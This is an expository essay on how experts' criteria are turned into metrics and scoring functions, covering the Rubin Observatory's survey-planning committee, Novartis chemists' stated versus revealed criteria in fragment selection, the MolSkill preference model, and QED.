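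| Metric | Even | Rolling | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmology | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Supernovae | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Faint galaxies | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The analyst divides each value by that of a baseline plan and adds the results. With Even as the baseline, Rolling scores 2/4 + 4/1 + 1/2 = 5. The full results are:

| Baseline | Even | Rolling | Deep | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 3 | 5 | 4.25 | Rolling |
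| Rolling | 4.25 | 3 | 5 | Deep |
| Deep | 5 | 4.25 | 3 | Even |

The choice of baseline determines which plan wins, even though the plans and metrics stay the same. The baseline comes last each time because doubling a metric adds 1 to the score, while halving one subtracts only 0.5. This is related to the range effect, in which rescaling an attribute implicitly changes its weight.

Multiplying the ratios solves this problem, since a new baseline then changes every plan's score by the same factor. In the example, all three plans tie. But the analyst must assume that doubling one group's metric makes up for halving another's. The result also depends on how each group measures success. The dark-energy metric is based on an area, so halving both uncertainties makes it four times as large. If the cosmologists reported the average uncertainty instead, the same improvement would count as a factor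 of two. A group with three metrics would also count three times unless the analyst decided otherwise, and that decision is again a judgment about whose science matters.

The SCOC does not add up its metrics, but the choice of reference plan still affects how large a change looks. Its 2026 comparison uses the new plan as the reference, so an older plan that does 20% better on some metric appears as a 20% gain. If the older plan were the reference, the same difference would appear as a 17% loss for the new plan.

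### What changed before the survey started

Some revisions came from simulations alone. The camera holds only five of its six filters at once, and the original plan swapped the ultraviolet filter, u, with the near-infrared filter, z, according to the phase of the Moon. Simulations showed that keeping z available helped supernova cosmology, especially in the deep fields, so the committee recommended swapping u with y, the reddest filter.

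In 2023, the observatory decided to coat all three mirrors with silver, which made the telescope more sensitive in every filter except u. Nearly all the metrics improved, but the committee knew that weaker u images would harm studies of distant galaxies and of the Milky Way's halo. It had no detailed metric for some of these studies, so it used the accuracy of galaxy distances estimated from colours as a stand-in, and tested different exposure times. It then recommended longer exposures in u (38 seconds) and 10% more u visits, and shortened each visit in the other filters by 0.8 seconds.

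The committee also recommended replacing pairs of 15-second exposures with single exposures of about 30 seconds. This saves the equivalent of 7% to 9% of the survey's time, and few astronomers had a strong use for the separate images. The change depended on tests showing that software could remove cosmic-ray marks from a single image. The plan for the start of the survey uses single exposures.

Experience with the finished telescope forced larger changes. Bianco (2026), in *Survey Cadence Optimization Committee’s Survey Start Recommendations*, reports about 10% fewer visits than the previous plan assumed. The new simulation allows more time for maintenance, engineering tests and faults, and assumes the telescope moves at 20% of its maximum speed. According to the running minutes of the SCOC (2024 onwards), the loss put the survey below its formal science requirements. Several metrics for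 changing objects fell sharply, including those for supernovae and for kilonovae, the explosions that follow collisions between neutron stars. Most metrics improved when another simulation combined the new strategy with the old amount of observing time, so the declines came from the lost time rather than the committee's new choices.

One of those choices concerned templates, the earlier images that software subtracts from new ones to reveal what has changed. The observatory had planned to build early templates from about three images, but work on early data showed that using fewer than five would leave holes from the gaps between the camera's chips. The committee added a scheduler tier that collects five good images per filter when the air is steady. This conflicted with the practice of photographing each patch of sky twice in a night, which helps astronomers track asteroids and measure the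 colours of short-lived events. An early version of the tier relaxed the pairing. The final version keeps the pairs but takes the images about 25 minutes apart instead of the usual 33.

The committee also favoured 20-second exposures for most template images, subject to a feasibility study. This would make templates available earlier but make most first-year images less sensitive. The metrics could not be used to assess this trade-off properly because none of them included the benefit of having templates sooner.

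So far, these revisions respond to the telescope's performance rather than the survey's discoveries. Rolling will not begin until the second year, so coverage should stay even until at least mid-2027. The Rubin Observatory (2026) still had rolling options on the agenda of a June 2026 workshop. The SCOC (2026) planned to issue recommendations every year, and expected to issue them much more often at first.

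### Committee judgment and the power of metrics

The strongest argument for a committee is that it can act on what the metrics leave out. A formula based on the available metrics would have favored the silver mirrors and done nothing about u. In another example, from the April 2026 minutes, the committee considered taking more images in u and the green filter, g, early in the survey, while an instrument in Arizona called DESI was still measuring the spectra of galaxies. Most metrics hardly changed, but the plan would have left gaps of several years in those filters over part of the sky, which would have severely harmed the study of short-lived events there. The committee wanted the community to examine the plan further.

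A committee can also accept a measured loss for an uncertain gain. In July 2024, the SCOC voted unanimously to let the telescope interrupt its survey for rare events, mainly the sources of gravitational waves. In simulations, these interruptions took 3% to 4% of the observing time and worsened some supernova and kilonova metrics by a few percent. The committee judged that the possible discoveries justified these losses, a decision a formula could have reached only if someone had already assigned those discoveries a numerical value.

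The drawback is that nobody can check such a judgment by recalculating it. Astronomers can read the committee's reasons and rerun the simulations, but they can't tell how much weight the committee gave to each group. The metrics don't measure agreement between the groups either, because they show how a plan affects each group's science, not how the scientists in that group would rank the plans.

Metrics also give influence to the groups that can write them. In 2019, the observatory's scientific advisers warned that many white papers only outlined a metric and that programming these metrics would take substantial effort. They wanted the simulation team to get the resources for this work. Minutes from the transients and variable stars collaboration (TVS, 2021) record a warning that metrics not in the official software by the end of that year would not count. Much of the programming was unpaid.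 Bianco and colleagues acknowledge that this favoured well-funded scientists with flexible jobs, both as contributors and as committee members, and may have favoured well-funded fields.

The dark-energy collaboration was the only one of the eight with an operating budget for such work. *Uniform Rolling* (2025) describes how the collaboration developed new metrics of evenness, which were central to its advice to the committee and led to the new rolling plans. This does not prove that cosmologists received more than their fair share, since a 35% loss was serious and astronomers who study galaxies also wanted even coverage. But when the committee compared the plans, the cosmologists already had their metrics, while astronomers who study the fastest events still had to produce their own.

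Replacing the committee with a formula would make this worse, because the formula would give no weight to science without a metric. A committee can make allowances, as it did for u, but only if someone tells it what is missing. Paying programmers to write metrics for groups that can't afford them, as the advisers suggested in 2019, would address the problem more directly.

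## The criteria chemists report and the criteria they use

An astronomer who writes a metric for the Rubin Observatory has to know what makes a survey good for their research. Interviews and direct weighting also require experts to know their own criteria. An expert's stated criteria are the reasons they give for their choices, and their revealed criteria are the attributes that statistically predict those choices. *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist* (Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues, 2012) compared the two among medicinal chemists, who design and select molecules that might become drugs, and found almost no relation between the chemists' stated and revealed criteria.

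The chemists worked for the drug company Novartis and were choosing fragments. A fragment is a molecule with a molecular weight below 300, smaller than a typical drug. Companies test collections of fragments against a protein involved in a disease. Chemists then take the fragments that bind to the protein and try to build them into larger, more drug-like molecules. The tests often find more candidates than a team can develop, and the team's choice of starting points affects which molecules it explores later.

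### Nineteen chemists and 3,685 fragments

Over two months, 19 chemists at three sites received eight batches of about 500 fragments. They marked the ones they would be willing to follow up if a screening test picked them out. The instructions were deliberately vague and did not say how many to choose. The researchers put 227 fragments in more than one batch, which gave them a rare measurement of how consistently each chemist judged the same fragment.

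The chemists accepted between 7% and 97% of the fragments, averaging 45%. Much of this variation came from how strict they meant to be. Those who said they had picked only the best fragments accepted 13% on average, while those who said they had excluded only the worst accepted 61%. So the chemists described their strictness fairly accurately, even if they were wrong about some of their criteria.

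Kutchukian and colleagues compared sets of choices using an index from 0 to 1 that combines the overlap in selections with the overlap in rejections. When chemists saw the same fragments again, the average similarity between their two sets of choices was 0.52 (range 0.37 to 0.82). Between different chemists, it was 0.28 (range 0.05 to 0.52).

Unlike kappa, this index is above 0 when agreement is due to chance alone. If two chemists each accept half of the fragments at random, a quarter of the set will be accepted by both and three quarters by at least one, so their selections overlap by a third. Their rejections overlap by the same amount, so the index is 0.33. If one accepts 30% and the other 60%, the index expected by chance is about 0.29. The chemists' average agreement with each other was therefore probably not much better than chance. They were clearly more consistent with themselves,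 but a chemist who accepts half of the fragments and scores 0.52 still changes nearly a third of the choices the second time, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.37.

At least 75% of the chemists agreed on only 313 fragments, or 8% of the set. This sharply limits how closely any single scoring function can match their votes. Even if 14 of the 19 chemists had agreed on each of the remaining fragments, a function that always followed the majority could match only about 76% of the votes.

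### Eight criteria named, two found

The researchers then fitted classifiers to each chemist's selections. They could draw on 72 measurable properties of a fragment, grouped into 14 types of information, such as size, polarity and ring topology (how many rings a molecule has and how they join). Their main classifier gives each level of a property a positive score if the chemist tended to accept fragments at that level and a negative score otherwise, then adds up the scores. It can also score combinations of properties.

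They began with the best classifier that used one type of information, and added another type only if this raised the ROC score by more than 0.009 on fragments not used for fitting. The ROC score is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen accepted fragment above a randomly chosen rejected one, so 0.5 is chance level.

This procedure stopped at two types of information for 16 of the 19 chemists, at one for another chemist, and at three for the remaining two. A second algorithm, a random forest, found an average of 1.6 types per chemist. But in a questionnaire after the last batch, the chemists named about eight properties each, and whether a chemist named a property did not predict whether it appeared in that chemist's classifier. The two algorithms tended to agree, and picked the same main criterion for 12 chemists.

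The clearest case is chemist 3, who mostly accepted larger fragments. Both algorithms identified size as this chemist's main criterion, but chemist 3 listed several important properties without mentioning it, even though the software displayed the number of heavy atoms with each structure by default. Chemist 10 did better, having written a list of features before the first batch and used it as a reminder throughout. Most of the listed features concerned rings, and they did show up in the selections, but chemist 10 also reported several other properties that neither algorithm found.

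Even chemists with the same revealed criterion could have opposite preferences. Ring topology was the most common main criterion, shared by eight chemists. Chemist 10 favoured one or two separate rings and disliked certain systems of three fused rings, while chemist 16 preferred the reverse. Both could truthfully tell an interviewer that rings matter most, and the interviewer might record this as agreement.

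Some preferences did not fit a weighted sum. Chemist 1 generally disliked fragments with atoms other than carbon in an aromatic ring, but accepted them if they also had a carboxylic acid group, perhaps because that group gives chemists a convenient place to attach other pieces. The value of one feature therefore depended on another, which violates preferential independence.

### What the classifiers could miss

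A chemist may use more than two criteria even if a classifier predicts their choices well from only two. Larger molecules tend to have more polar groups, so if a chemist considers both size and polarity, a classifier that already includes one may gain too little from the other to keep it. The criterion a chemist reports may also be a goal that they judge using the criteria the classifier finds. For example, a chemist who says they look for molecules that are "easy to synthesise" may judge this from the rings and functional groups.

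The choice of fragments also limited what the classifiers could find. Novartis had already removed molecules with undesirable groups, poor solubility or extreme values of certain physical properties. Even a chemist who cared a lot about solubility would have had little reason to reject any of the remaining fragments because of it.

Rare vetoes are even harder to detect. Suppose a chemist accepts half of the fragments but always rejects those with a certain toxic group, which only 18 of the 3,685 contain. These 18 make up about 1% of the rejections. Even if the classifier had ranked them no better than chance, adding the veto would raise its ROC score by only about 0.005. The procedure would leave out the veto, even though the chemist might rightly call it essential.

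Kutchukian and colleagues tested their method on programs that chose among the same fragments using one to four known rules and made the wrong choice 5% of the time. The classifiers recovered up to four criteria, and could also recover a rule in which the right fragment size depended on polarity. When the programs chose at random, no classifier scored above 0.55, so the method did not find convincing criteria where there were none.

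This is good evidence that the method has no built-in tendency to stop at two criteria. But the simulated selectors were much more consistent than the chemists. A simulated selector with a 5% error rate repeats about 90% of its choices, which gives a similarity of about 0.83 if it accepts half of the fragments. The most consistent chemist scored 0.82, and the average was 0.52. That much inconsistency can hide a weak third or fourth criterion. The researchers also did not simulate a selector with eight weak criteria or one with a rare veto, the alternatives that would best reconcile the chemists' reports with their choices.

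So the figure of two is better read as the number of criteria that were strong and common enough to detect. Missed vetoes could explain why the algorithms did not find some properties that chemists named, but not why chemist 3 did not mention size. Size might have stood in for a correlated property, but it predicted the choices better than any other property the researchers tried.

Research on everyday choices challenges the wider claim that people don't know their own criteria. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025) compared the weights people said they gave each attribute with the weights that best fitted their choices. The average correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across its studies, higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. Between a third and a half of participants also correctly described their whole method of choosing, two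 to three times the rate expected by chance. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, an article on how parents choose schools, reports that correlations in earlier research were typically 0.40 to 0.70.

These results make it unlikely that experts are generally unaware of their criteria. The chemists had a harder task because they made thousands of choices from drawings of molecules and then had to work out for themselves which properties had mattered. People may report their weights much more accurately when they choose among options with a few clearly defined attributes. If so, an analyst could get more accurate answers by asking about criteria soon after a short set of choices.

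### When the model beats the expert

A model that uses only two criteria may do as well as the expert, or better. In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists studied replacing an expert with a weighted sum fitted to the expert's own judgments, which they called bootstrapping. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) fitted a model to the judgments of each of 29 clinical psychologists, who had used 11 personality-test scores to judge whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was neurotic or psychotic. The fitting did not use the patients' actual diagnoses, yet 86% of the models predicted these diagnoses better than the psychologists they were fitted to.

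The improvement was small. The average correlation with the diagnosis rose from 0.28 to 0.31. Goldberg used a known formula to explain where it came from:

expert's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

model's accuracy = G × Rₑ

Here Rₑ is how well the best weighted sum predicts the diagnosis, Rₛ is how well a weighted sum predicts the expert's ratings, and G is the correlation between those two weighted sums. C measures any valid judgment that a weighted sum can't capture. The averages were 0.46 for Rₑ, 0.77 for Rₛ, 0.68 for G and 0.08 for C. The model's accuracy is therefore 0.31, and the expert's is 0.29, with 0.24 from the first term and 0.05 from the second. Replacing the expert with the model gains 0.07 because the model is perfectly consistent, and loses 0.05 because the model omits the judgment that C measures.

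Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists also removed much of the inconsistency. The averaged ratings had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnosis, higher than the typical model's, and fitting a model to them did not improve it further.

Consistency alone may not show that a model has captured anything special about the expert. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared models of experts with weighted sums whose weights were random except for their sign, so that each attribute at least counted in the right direction. The figures are correlations with the true outcome:

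| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Graduate students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings by university staff | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values of ellipses set by a formula | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

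The models beat the judges every time, but random weights did about as well as the models, and equal weights did better than both. Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing which attributes to look at and which direction is better for each, but are bad at combining them.

In the one published exception Dawes knew of, 43 bank loan officers predicted which firms would go bankrupt slightly better than their models did (74% correct against 72%). Goldberg later rescaled the financial ratios, which had very uneven distributions, and found that 72% of the models then beat the officers. A model's advantage can therefore depend on how the analyst encodes the attributes.

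It would be risky to apply this research directly to fragments. Equal weights work when people know whether each factor is good or bad, as they do with test scores, but chemists 10 and 16 disagreed about fused rings. The study also did not test whether the selected fragments led to better drugs than the rejected ones, so there was no outcome to predict. A model of a chemist would apply the chemist's preferences more consistently than the chemist does, including any bad ones.

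### Weights from interviews and weights from choices

Suppose an analyst had interviewed the Novartis chemists and built an objective function for each one, giving equal weight to the eight properties that chemist named. The two criteria revealed by the chemist's choices would together have carried only a quarter of the total weight, and less if the chemist had not named both. Chemist 3 did not name size, so it would have had a weight of zero. The function would have looked thorough, and the chemist might well have approved it, but it would have predicted the chemist's choices poorly.

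Analysts can test an expert's stated formula by asking the expert to make only a few hundred choices and checking how well the formula predicts them. If a model fitted to the choices predicts them much better, the expert should see its weights, as in the ReRank interface for rover scientists. Shown such weights, Chemist 3 might have decided that larger fragments really were better starting points, or that the preference was an unhelpful habit. A model fitted to choices can't distinguish these possibilities, so analysts still need to interview the expert. Interviews are also the better way to collect vetoes, which an expert can state in a sentence but a classifier may need thousands of examples to detect.

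### Agreement on what to reject

The chemists rejected 265 of the 313 consensus fragments and accepted 48. Kutchukian and colleagues concluded that chemists agree more about what is bad than about what is good. They argued that a general tendency to reject could not explain this, because the chemists accepted 45% of fragments on average.

A calculation of what chance would produce casts doubt on that argument. If 19 chemists each accepted 45% of the fragments at random, at least 15 of them would agree to reject about 2.8% of the set and to accept about 0.3%. With a threshold as high as 75%, the small difference between 55% rejection and 45% acceptance becomes a ratio of about ten to one. The actual ratio was between five and six to one. Both kinds of consensus were more common than chance predicts, but the imbalance between them does not show that chemists share a clearer idea of bad fragments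 than of good ones.

The researchers also found that the seven chemists closest to the group consensus agreed with each other unusually often on rejections, but not on selections. This adds little, because the researchers identified the seven by their votes on the consensus fragments, most of which the group had agreed to reject.

*Assessment of the Consistency of Medicinal Chemists in Reviewing Sets of Compounds* (Lajiness, Maggiora and Shanmugasundaram, 2004) reports an earlier experiment with 13 chemists at the drug company Pharmacia, who were removing undesirable molecules from a list of about 22,000 that the company might buy. The researchers divided the list into 11 parts and secretly added to each the same 250 molecules, which a very experienced colleague had already rejected. Most of the chemists reviewed two parts and therefore saw these molecules twice. The chemists were not very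 consistent in what they rejected, so one chemist's rejections are an unreliable basis for a filter, even if that chemist is senior.

Pooled rejections can still be more useful for building a filter than pooled selections are for building a ranking. A filter can cover only the clear cases and leave the rest for people to judge, whereas a ranking has to order all the fragments, including the 92% on which the Novartis chemists reached no consensus. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe told Chemistry World that 7% was about the share of bad compounds he would want to remove from such a collection.

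How a question is worded may matter as much as who answers it. Chris Lipinski, who devised a widely used rule of thumb for drug-like molecules, told the magazine that chemists agree much more when they are asked whether they see any possible concern and, if so, whether they are optimistic about fixing it. Lipinski gave no figures, but earlier studies cited by Kutchukian and colleagues also suggest that chemists agree more on specific questions. When chemists rated how easy molecules would be to synthesise, the squared correlation between their ratings was 0.73 to 0.84 in one study and 0.50 to 0.63 in another. For the vaguer question of how drug-like a molecule is, it was 0.40 to 0.56. Asking which of two molecules is better, the approach used in *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, removes differences in how strictly chemists rate but leaves "better"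 undefined.

Even a filter that most chemists endorse can remove good molecules. Lowe (2015) admits that chemists tend to reject what they do not recognise, and gives the example of metformin, a very widely used diabetes drug that is "a small, strange-looking thing, full of nitrogens". Lajiness and colleagues point out that removing a molecule from a list also effectively removes others with similar structures. Nobody then tests these molecules, so the mistake goes unnoticed. A company could look for such mistakes by testing a small random sample of the molecules its filter rejects.

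## A scoring function learned from chemists' choices between molecules

When chemists accept or reject molecules one at a time, their answers depend heavily on how strict they mean to be, as the Novartis fragment study found. In 2023, researchers at Novartis and Microsoft avoided this problem by showing chemists two molecules at a time and asking which they preferred. *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning* describes how they used more than 5,000 of these choices, made by 35 Novartis chemists, to train a scoring function called MolSkill. MolSkill can score molecules no chemist has seen, so a company can use it to sort tens of thousands of candidates.

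The question was deliberately vague. The chemists had to imagine an early search for starting points for an oral drug and say which of the two molecules they would follow up. The researchers wanted a quick gut reaction, so they let each chemist decide whether to consider ease of synthesis, resemblance to known drugs or something else. They regard this as a main limitation. In a real project, chemists would also see measurements or predictions of how active each molecule is and how the body handles it. MolSkill therefore approximates a chemist's first impression of a structure, which is only one factor in whether a team makes the molecule.

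### From choices to scores

MolSkill uses the Bradley–Terry model with scores from a neural network. The network takes counts of a molecule's small substructures and a list of its computed properties, and outputs a single score. The same network scores both molecules in a pair, and the difference between the scores gives the probability that a chemist prefers one to the other.

Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss called binary cross-entropy. For each pair, this is −ln P, where P is the probability the network gave to the molecule the chemist chose. The loss is 0.22 if that probability was 80%, 0.69 if it was 50% and 1.61 if it was 20%, so confident mistakes increase the loss most. Adding 10 to every score would not change any prediction, so the researchers added a very small penalty on large scores to keep them centred on zero. In the published scores, a lower number is better.

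Because the network scores molecules by their structure, it can learn from molecules that appear in only one pair. Counting how often each molecule won would have required showing each one in many pairs, so the same 5,000 questions would have covered far fewer molecules. The molecules came from a pool of 1.8 million in ChEMBL, a public database drawn largely from published medicinal chemistry.

After every 1,000 answers, the researchers drew many new pairs at random and asked the chemists to compare those for which the network's predictions were least certain. To measure uncertainty, they ran the network 100 times on each pair, switching off a random fifth of its internal units each time, and recorded how much the predicted difference in scores varied. They also sorted the molecules into 1,000 clusters of similar structures and allowed only one comparison between any two clusters in a batch.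 These steps focus the chemists' time on the pairs that should improve the network most. But the resulting answers are not a random sample, and the chemists may have found these pairs harder than ordinary ones.

### How far the chemists agreed

Two preliminary rounds, with 9 and 14 chemists, tested whether chemists' choices were consistent enough to learn from. In each round, all the chemists judged the same 200 pairs, then judged 20 of them again in a new order and position. Kappa between chemists was 0.40 in the first round and 0.32 in the second. If both answers are equally common, these values correspond to agreement on 70% and 66% of pairs.

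Kappa for the chemists' self-consistency averaged 0.60 and 0.59 in the two rounds, which corresponds to repeating about 80% of choices. The researchers also report raw percentages, which average about 90% in both rounds and are hard to reconcile with these kappas. Individual chemists' kappas ranged from 0.16 to 1, but 20 pairs are too few to say much about one person.

Both kinds of agreement were higher than in the fragment study, where chemists agreed with each other little more than they would by chance. The researchers partly attribute this to the paired format. That is plausible, but the studies also differed in other ways. The two molecules in a pair came from different clusters, so they usually looked quite different. The repeated pairs were also in the same set of 220 questions, so some chemists may have remembered their first answer. In the fragment study, the repeats were in separate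 batches spread over two months.

### Deriving the agreement ceiling

Kappa puts a limit on how accurately any single scoring function can predict these choices. Suppose a share p of all chemists would choose the left-hand molecule of a pair, and let d be the distance between p and one half. Two chemists picked at random make the same choice with probability

p² + (1 − p)² = ½ + 2d²

If the left and right molecules win equally often overall, chance agreement is ½. Kappa is then

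κ = (½ + 2 × mean of d² − ½) / (1 − ½) = 4 × mean of d²

The best a function can do on any pair is to pick the majority's favourite, which matches a random chemist with probability ½ + d. Its accuracy over all pairs is therefore ½ plus the mean of d. The mean of d cannot exceed the square root of the mean of d², which is √κ/2, so

accuracy ≤ (1 + √κ) / 2

This gives an accuracy ceiling of about 82% for a kappa of 0.40 and 78% for 0.32. A function can reach the ceiling only if the chemists split in the same proportion on every pair, such as 82 to 18. If they were instead unanimous on 40% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest, kappa would still be 0.40, but the best function would be right only 70% of the time. The true limit is therefore between 70% and 82% for the first round, and between 66% and 78% for the second.

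The derivation assumes that chemists choose independently of each other, that the two sides are balanced, and that the function gives everyone the same answer. Balance is a reasonable approximation, since each chemist chose a given side between 47% and 57% of the time. The kappas are estimates from 200 pairs and a few chemists, so the ceilings are approximate too. A function fitted to one chemist has a higher ceiling. The same formula gives 89% for the self-consistency of 0.60, assuming that chemists did not rely on memory when they judged the repeated pairs.

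### What an AUROC of 0.74 means

The researchers measured MolSkill's predictions by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the ROC score from the fragment study applied to pairs. It is the probability that the model favours the left-hand molecule more strongly in a pair where the chemist chose the left one than in a pair where the chemist chose the right one.

The researchers repeatedly trained the model on four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest. AUROC rose from 0.60 with 1,000 pairs to above 0.74 with 5,000, and was still rising when data collection ended. AUROC levelled off at about 0.75 on the preliminary pairs, which were kept out of training.

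AUROC differs from accuracy because it also depends on how strongly the model favours one molecule over the other. Suppose a model favours the chosen molecule by 3 points in two thirds of pairs, and the other molecule by 1 point in the rest. Its accuracy is 67% and its AUROC is 0.89. If the margins are swapped, so that it favours the chosen molecule by 1 point and the other molecule by 3, its accuracy is still 67% but its AUROC falls to 0.44.

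The ceiling on accuracy therefore does not apply to AUROC. For example, if the share of chemists who preferred the left-hand molecule were spread evenly between 0% and 100% across the pairs, kappa would be 0.33. The best possible function would then have an accuracy of 75% but an AUROC of 0.83.

If the model's margins in favour of the chosen molecule follow a bell curve, an AUROC of 0.60 corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 57%, and 0.75 to roughly 68%. On this untested assumption, MolSkill predicted a chemist's choices on the preliminary pairs about as well as another chemist's choices would have, though it may still have been somewhat below the ceiling.

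### Removed pairs and pooled chemists

After the first preliminary round, chemists complained that some pairs forced them to choose between two molecules with groups known to be toxic. So the researchers applied Novartis's NIBR filters, which remove every molecule that contains an undesirable substructure. They also dropped pairs in which both molecules were very flexible or had many fused rings.

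Removing these pairs made the survey less frustrating, but it hid the fact that a chemist may want neither molecule. A pairwise choice records which molecule is better, but not whether either is good enough. MolSkill therefore has no natural pass mark, and it will still rank one molecule first if a company gives it a thousand bad ones.

The filters also removed easy pairs in which only one molecule had an undesirable group. That may be one reason kappa fell from 0.40 to 0.32 in the second round, although the group of chemists also changed. Since MolSkill learned only from molecules that had passed the filters, its scores for other molecules are extrapolations. The researchers tell users to run the filters first, but a user who forgets will still get a normal-looking score.

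The researchers also decided to give each pair in the main collection to only one chemist and to treat all 35 chemists as a single source of answers. That way, 5,000 answers can cover 5,000 pairs instead of, say, 500 pairs with ten answers each. But nobody can calculate agreement between chemists on the pairs that trained the model. The preliminary kappas may not apply to these pairs, since the researchers chose many of them for their uncertainty.

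Pooling also makes a stable division among chemists look like indecision. If 60% of chemists always prefer fused rings and 40% always avoid them, the pooled answers are the same as if every chemist chose fused rings 60% of the time. The model learns a mild preference that none of them holds. The fragment study had found two Novartis chemists with opposite preferences of this kind. Chemists who answer more questions also have more influence on a pooled score, even if their judgment is no better. Giving a tenth of the pairs to a second chemist would have taken about 500 answers and shown how much the chemists disagreed.

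### Pushing the score too far

The researchers also used MolSkill to steer a program that generates new molecules. The program writes molecules as strings of text, trains on those with the best scores and repeats the process. When the researchers steered it towards good scores, it produced molecules with reasonably sized parts and groups common in drugs, but steering it towards bad scores produced long flexible chains, reactive groups and other features that chemists avoid.

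This worked only up to a point. Existing molecules have MolSkill scores between about −9 and 9. When the generator pushed the score beyond this range, some of the results were odd and others were not valid molecules. The researchers attribute this to the generator exploiting the scoring function in areas of chemistry that the function's training data did not cover. They recommend limiting the score or stopping the search near the edge of the range.

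Over-optimisation of this kind is likely whenever a search is much larger than the set of examples the score was learned from. Suppose that higher scores are better, a familiar molecule is worth 5 points to the chemists, and the model's error has a standard deviation of 1. A strange molecule is worth 2 points, but the model learned from fewer such structures, so its error has a standard deviation of 3. About one in 100 strange molecules will score above 9, compared with one in 30,000 familiar ones. A generator that keeps only the highest-scoring molecules will therefore collect mostly strange ones, even though the chemists would prefer the familiar ones.

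A cap on the score reduces this effect but does not remove it, because a strange molecule can also get an undeserved score within the normal range. The cap may also exclude a molecule that is better than any the chemists saw. Measuring how far each new molecule is from the training examples would be a more direct safeguard. The researchers judged the generated molecules by looking at some of them. A stricter test would have put these molecules into new pairs and checked whether the chemists still preferred the ones with better scores.

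### Comparison with a formula for drug-likeness

Long before MolSkill, many companies and researchers ranked molecules with the quantitative estimate of drug-likeness, or QED. Bickerton, Paolini and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying the chemical beauty of drugs*, built it from the properties of 771 approved oral drugs. For each of eight properties, such as molecular mass and the number of undesirable substructures, they fitted a curve that is high where many drugs lie and low where few do. The curve turns the property into a desirability dᵢ, and the score is a weighted geometric mean:

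QED = exp( Σ wᵢ ln dᵢ / Σ wᵢ )

Because the formula multiplies desirabilities instead of adding them, one bad property can pull down the whole score, by an amount that depends on its weight. Suppose a molecule is ideal in seven properties and has a desirability of 0.1 in the eighth. QED falls to 0.57 if the eighth property is undesirable substructures, which has a weight of 0.95, but only to 0.97 if it is the number of hydrogen-bond acceptors, which has a weight of 0.05.

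Bickerton and colleagues computed these weights instead of having experts choose them. They searched for the combinations that maximise the information content of the scores across the approved drugs, and averaged the best 1,000. Properties that largely duplicate others received little weight because they add little information, not because anyone judged them less important to a drug.

They did compare QED scores with chemists' opinions. At the drug company AstraZeneca, 79 chemists each reviewed about 200 molecules and said which ones they would work on if a screening test picked them out. Mean QED was 0.67 for the attractive molecules and 0.49 for the unattractive ones. It was only 0.34 for those rejected as too complex, so the other rejected molecules, most of them "too simple", must have averaged about 0.58. QED evidently captures chemists' dislike of complexity better than their dislike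 of simplicity. The survey covered 17,117 molecules, so most of them probably had only one judge, and we cannot tell from the results how much the chemists agreed.

The MolSkill researchers argue that their score adds something new because its correlation with QED and other standard measures never exceeds 0.4 in absolute value. The strongest correlation was with QED. However, the researchers had removed molecules with a QED below 0.2 or above 0.9 before collecting the chemists' choices. Cutting off the extremes of a measure usually weakens its correlations, so the score and QED may be more closely related than this figure suggests.

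The researchers then tested whether each score could separate drugs and drug-like molecules from molecules that a computer had assembled by combining atoms in every permitted way. MolSkill separated them well and QED did not. But the computer-made molecules were much smaller, and QED tends to fall as molecules grow, while MolSkill's score does not. When the researchers removed larger molecules from the drug-like sets, QED could separate them too. For approved drugs with about 17 atoms other than hydrogen, both scores were close to chance. MolSkill did better for molecules with more than 30 such atoms, so it has an advantage for larger molecules, but the overall comparison exaggerates it.

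*Getting Inside the Mind of the Medicinal Chemist with Machine Learning* (Practical Cheminformatics, 2023) independently tested MolSkill on marketed drugs, random ChEMBL molecules and two less desirable sets. One of these sets contained ChEMBL molecules that had failed filters for problematic groups, and the other contained "odd" molecules, which a program had made by altering existing ones until they had ring systems absent from ChEMBL. Both MolSkill and QED gave better scores to the drugs and random ChEMBL molecules than to the less desirable sets. MolSkill also rated the random ChEMBL molecules slightly above the marketed drugs, a reminder that a chemist's first impression of a molecule differs from its success as a medicine.

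The blog's author would probably still choose QED because it is easier to understand. The MolSkill researchers replied in the comments that the trial had skipped the NIBR filters. When they applied the filters and repeated the analysis, only MolSkill distinguished the odd molecules from the ordinary ones. The trial without filters is still informative because the author deliberately used MolSkill the way it would be used on a typical project.

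A third measure, the synthetic accessibility score, identified the odd molecules most clearly. It is based on how often a molecule's fragments occur in a large public database, so it penalises structures unlike those people have made before. This simple measure may be more useful for rejecting a generator's implausible output than a model of chemists' preferences. But none of these comparisons tests over-optimisation, because the program that made the odd molecules was not searching for good MolSkill scores.

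### Language models and the same choices

In *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025) tested whether general-purpose language models, which are trained on a great deal of chemistry text, can predict chemists' preferences without new data. As part of a benchmark called ChemBench, they took 1,000 random pairs from the MolSkill data, wrote the molecules as text and asked the models the same question as the chemists. The models often did no better than guessing. On a set of other chemistry questions, the strongest model, OpenAI's o1-preview, had scored almost twice as high as the best human participant.

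With 1,000 pairs, a model needs an accuracy above about 53% to be clearly better than guessing. MolSkill's results show that the choices have a pattern, but MolSkill was trained on thousands of answers from the same group of chemists, while the language models had only general knowledge. Each pair also had only one chemist's answer. If agreement was similar to that in the preliminary rounds, even a model that always chose the molecule most chemists preferred would have been wrong on roughly a fifth to a third of the pairs.

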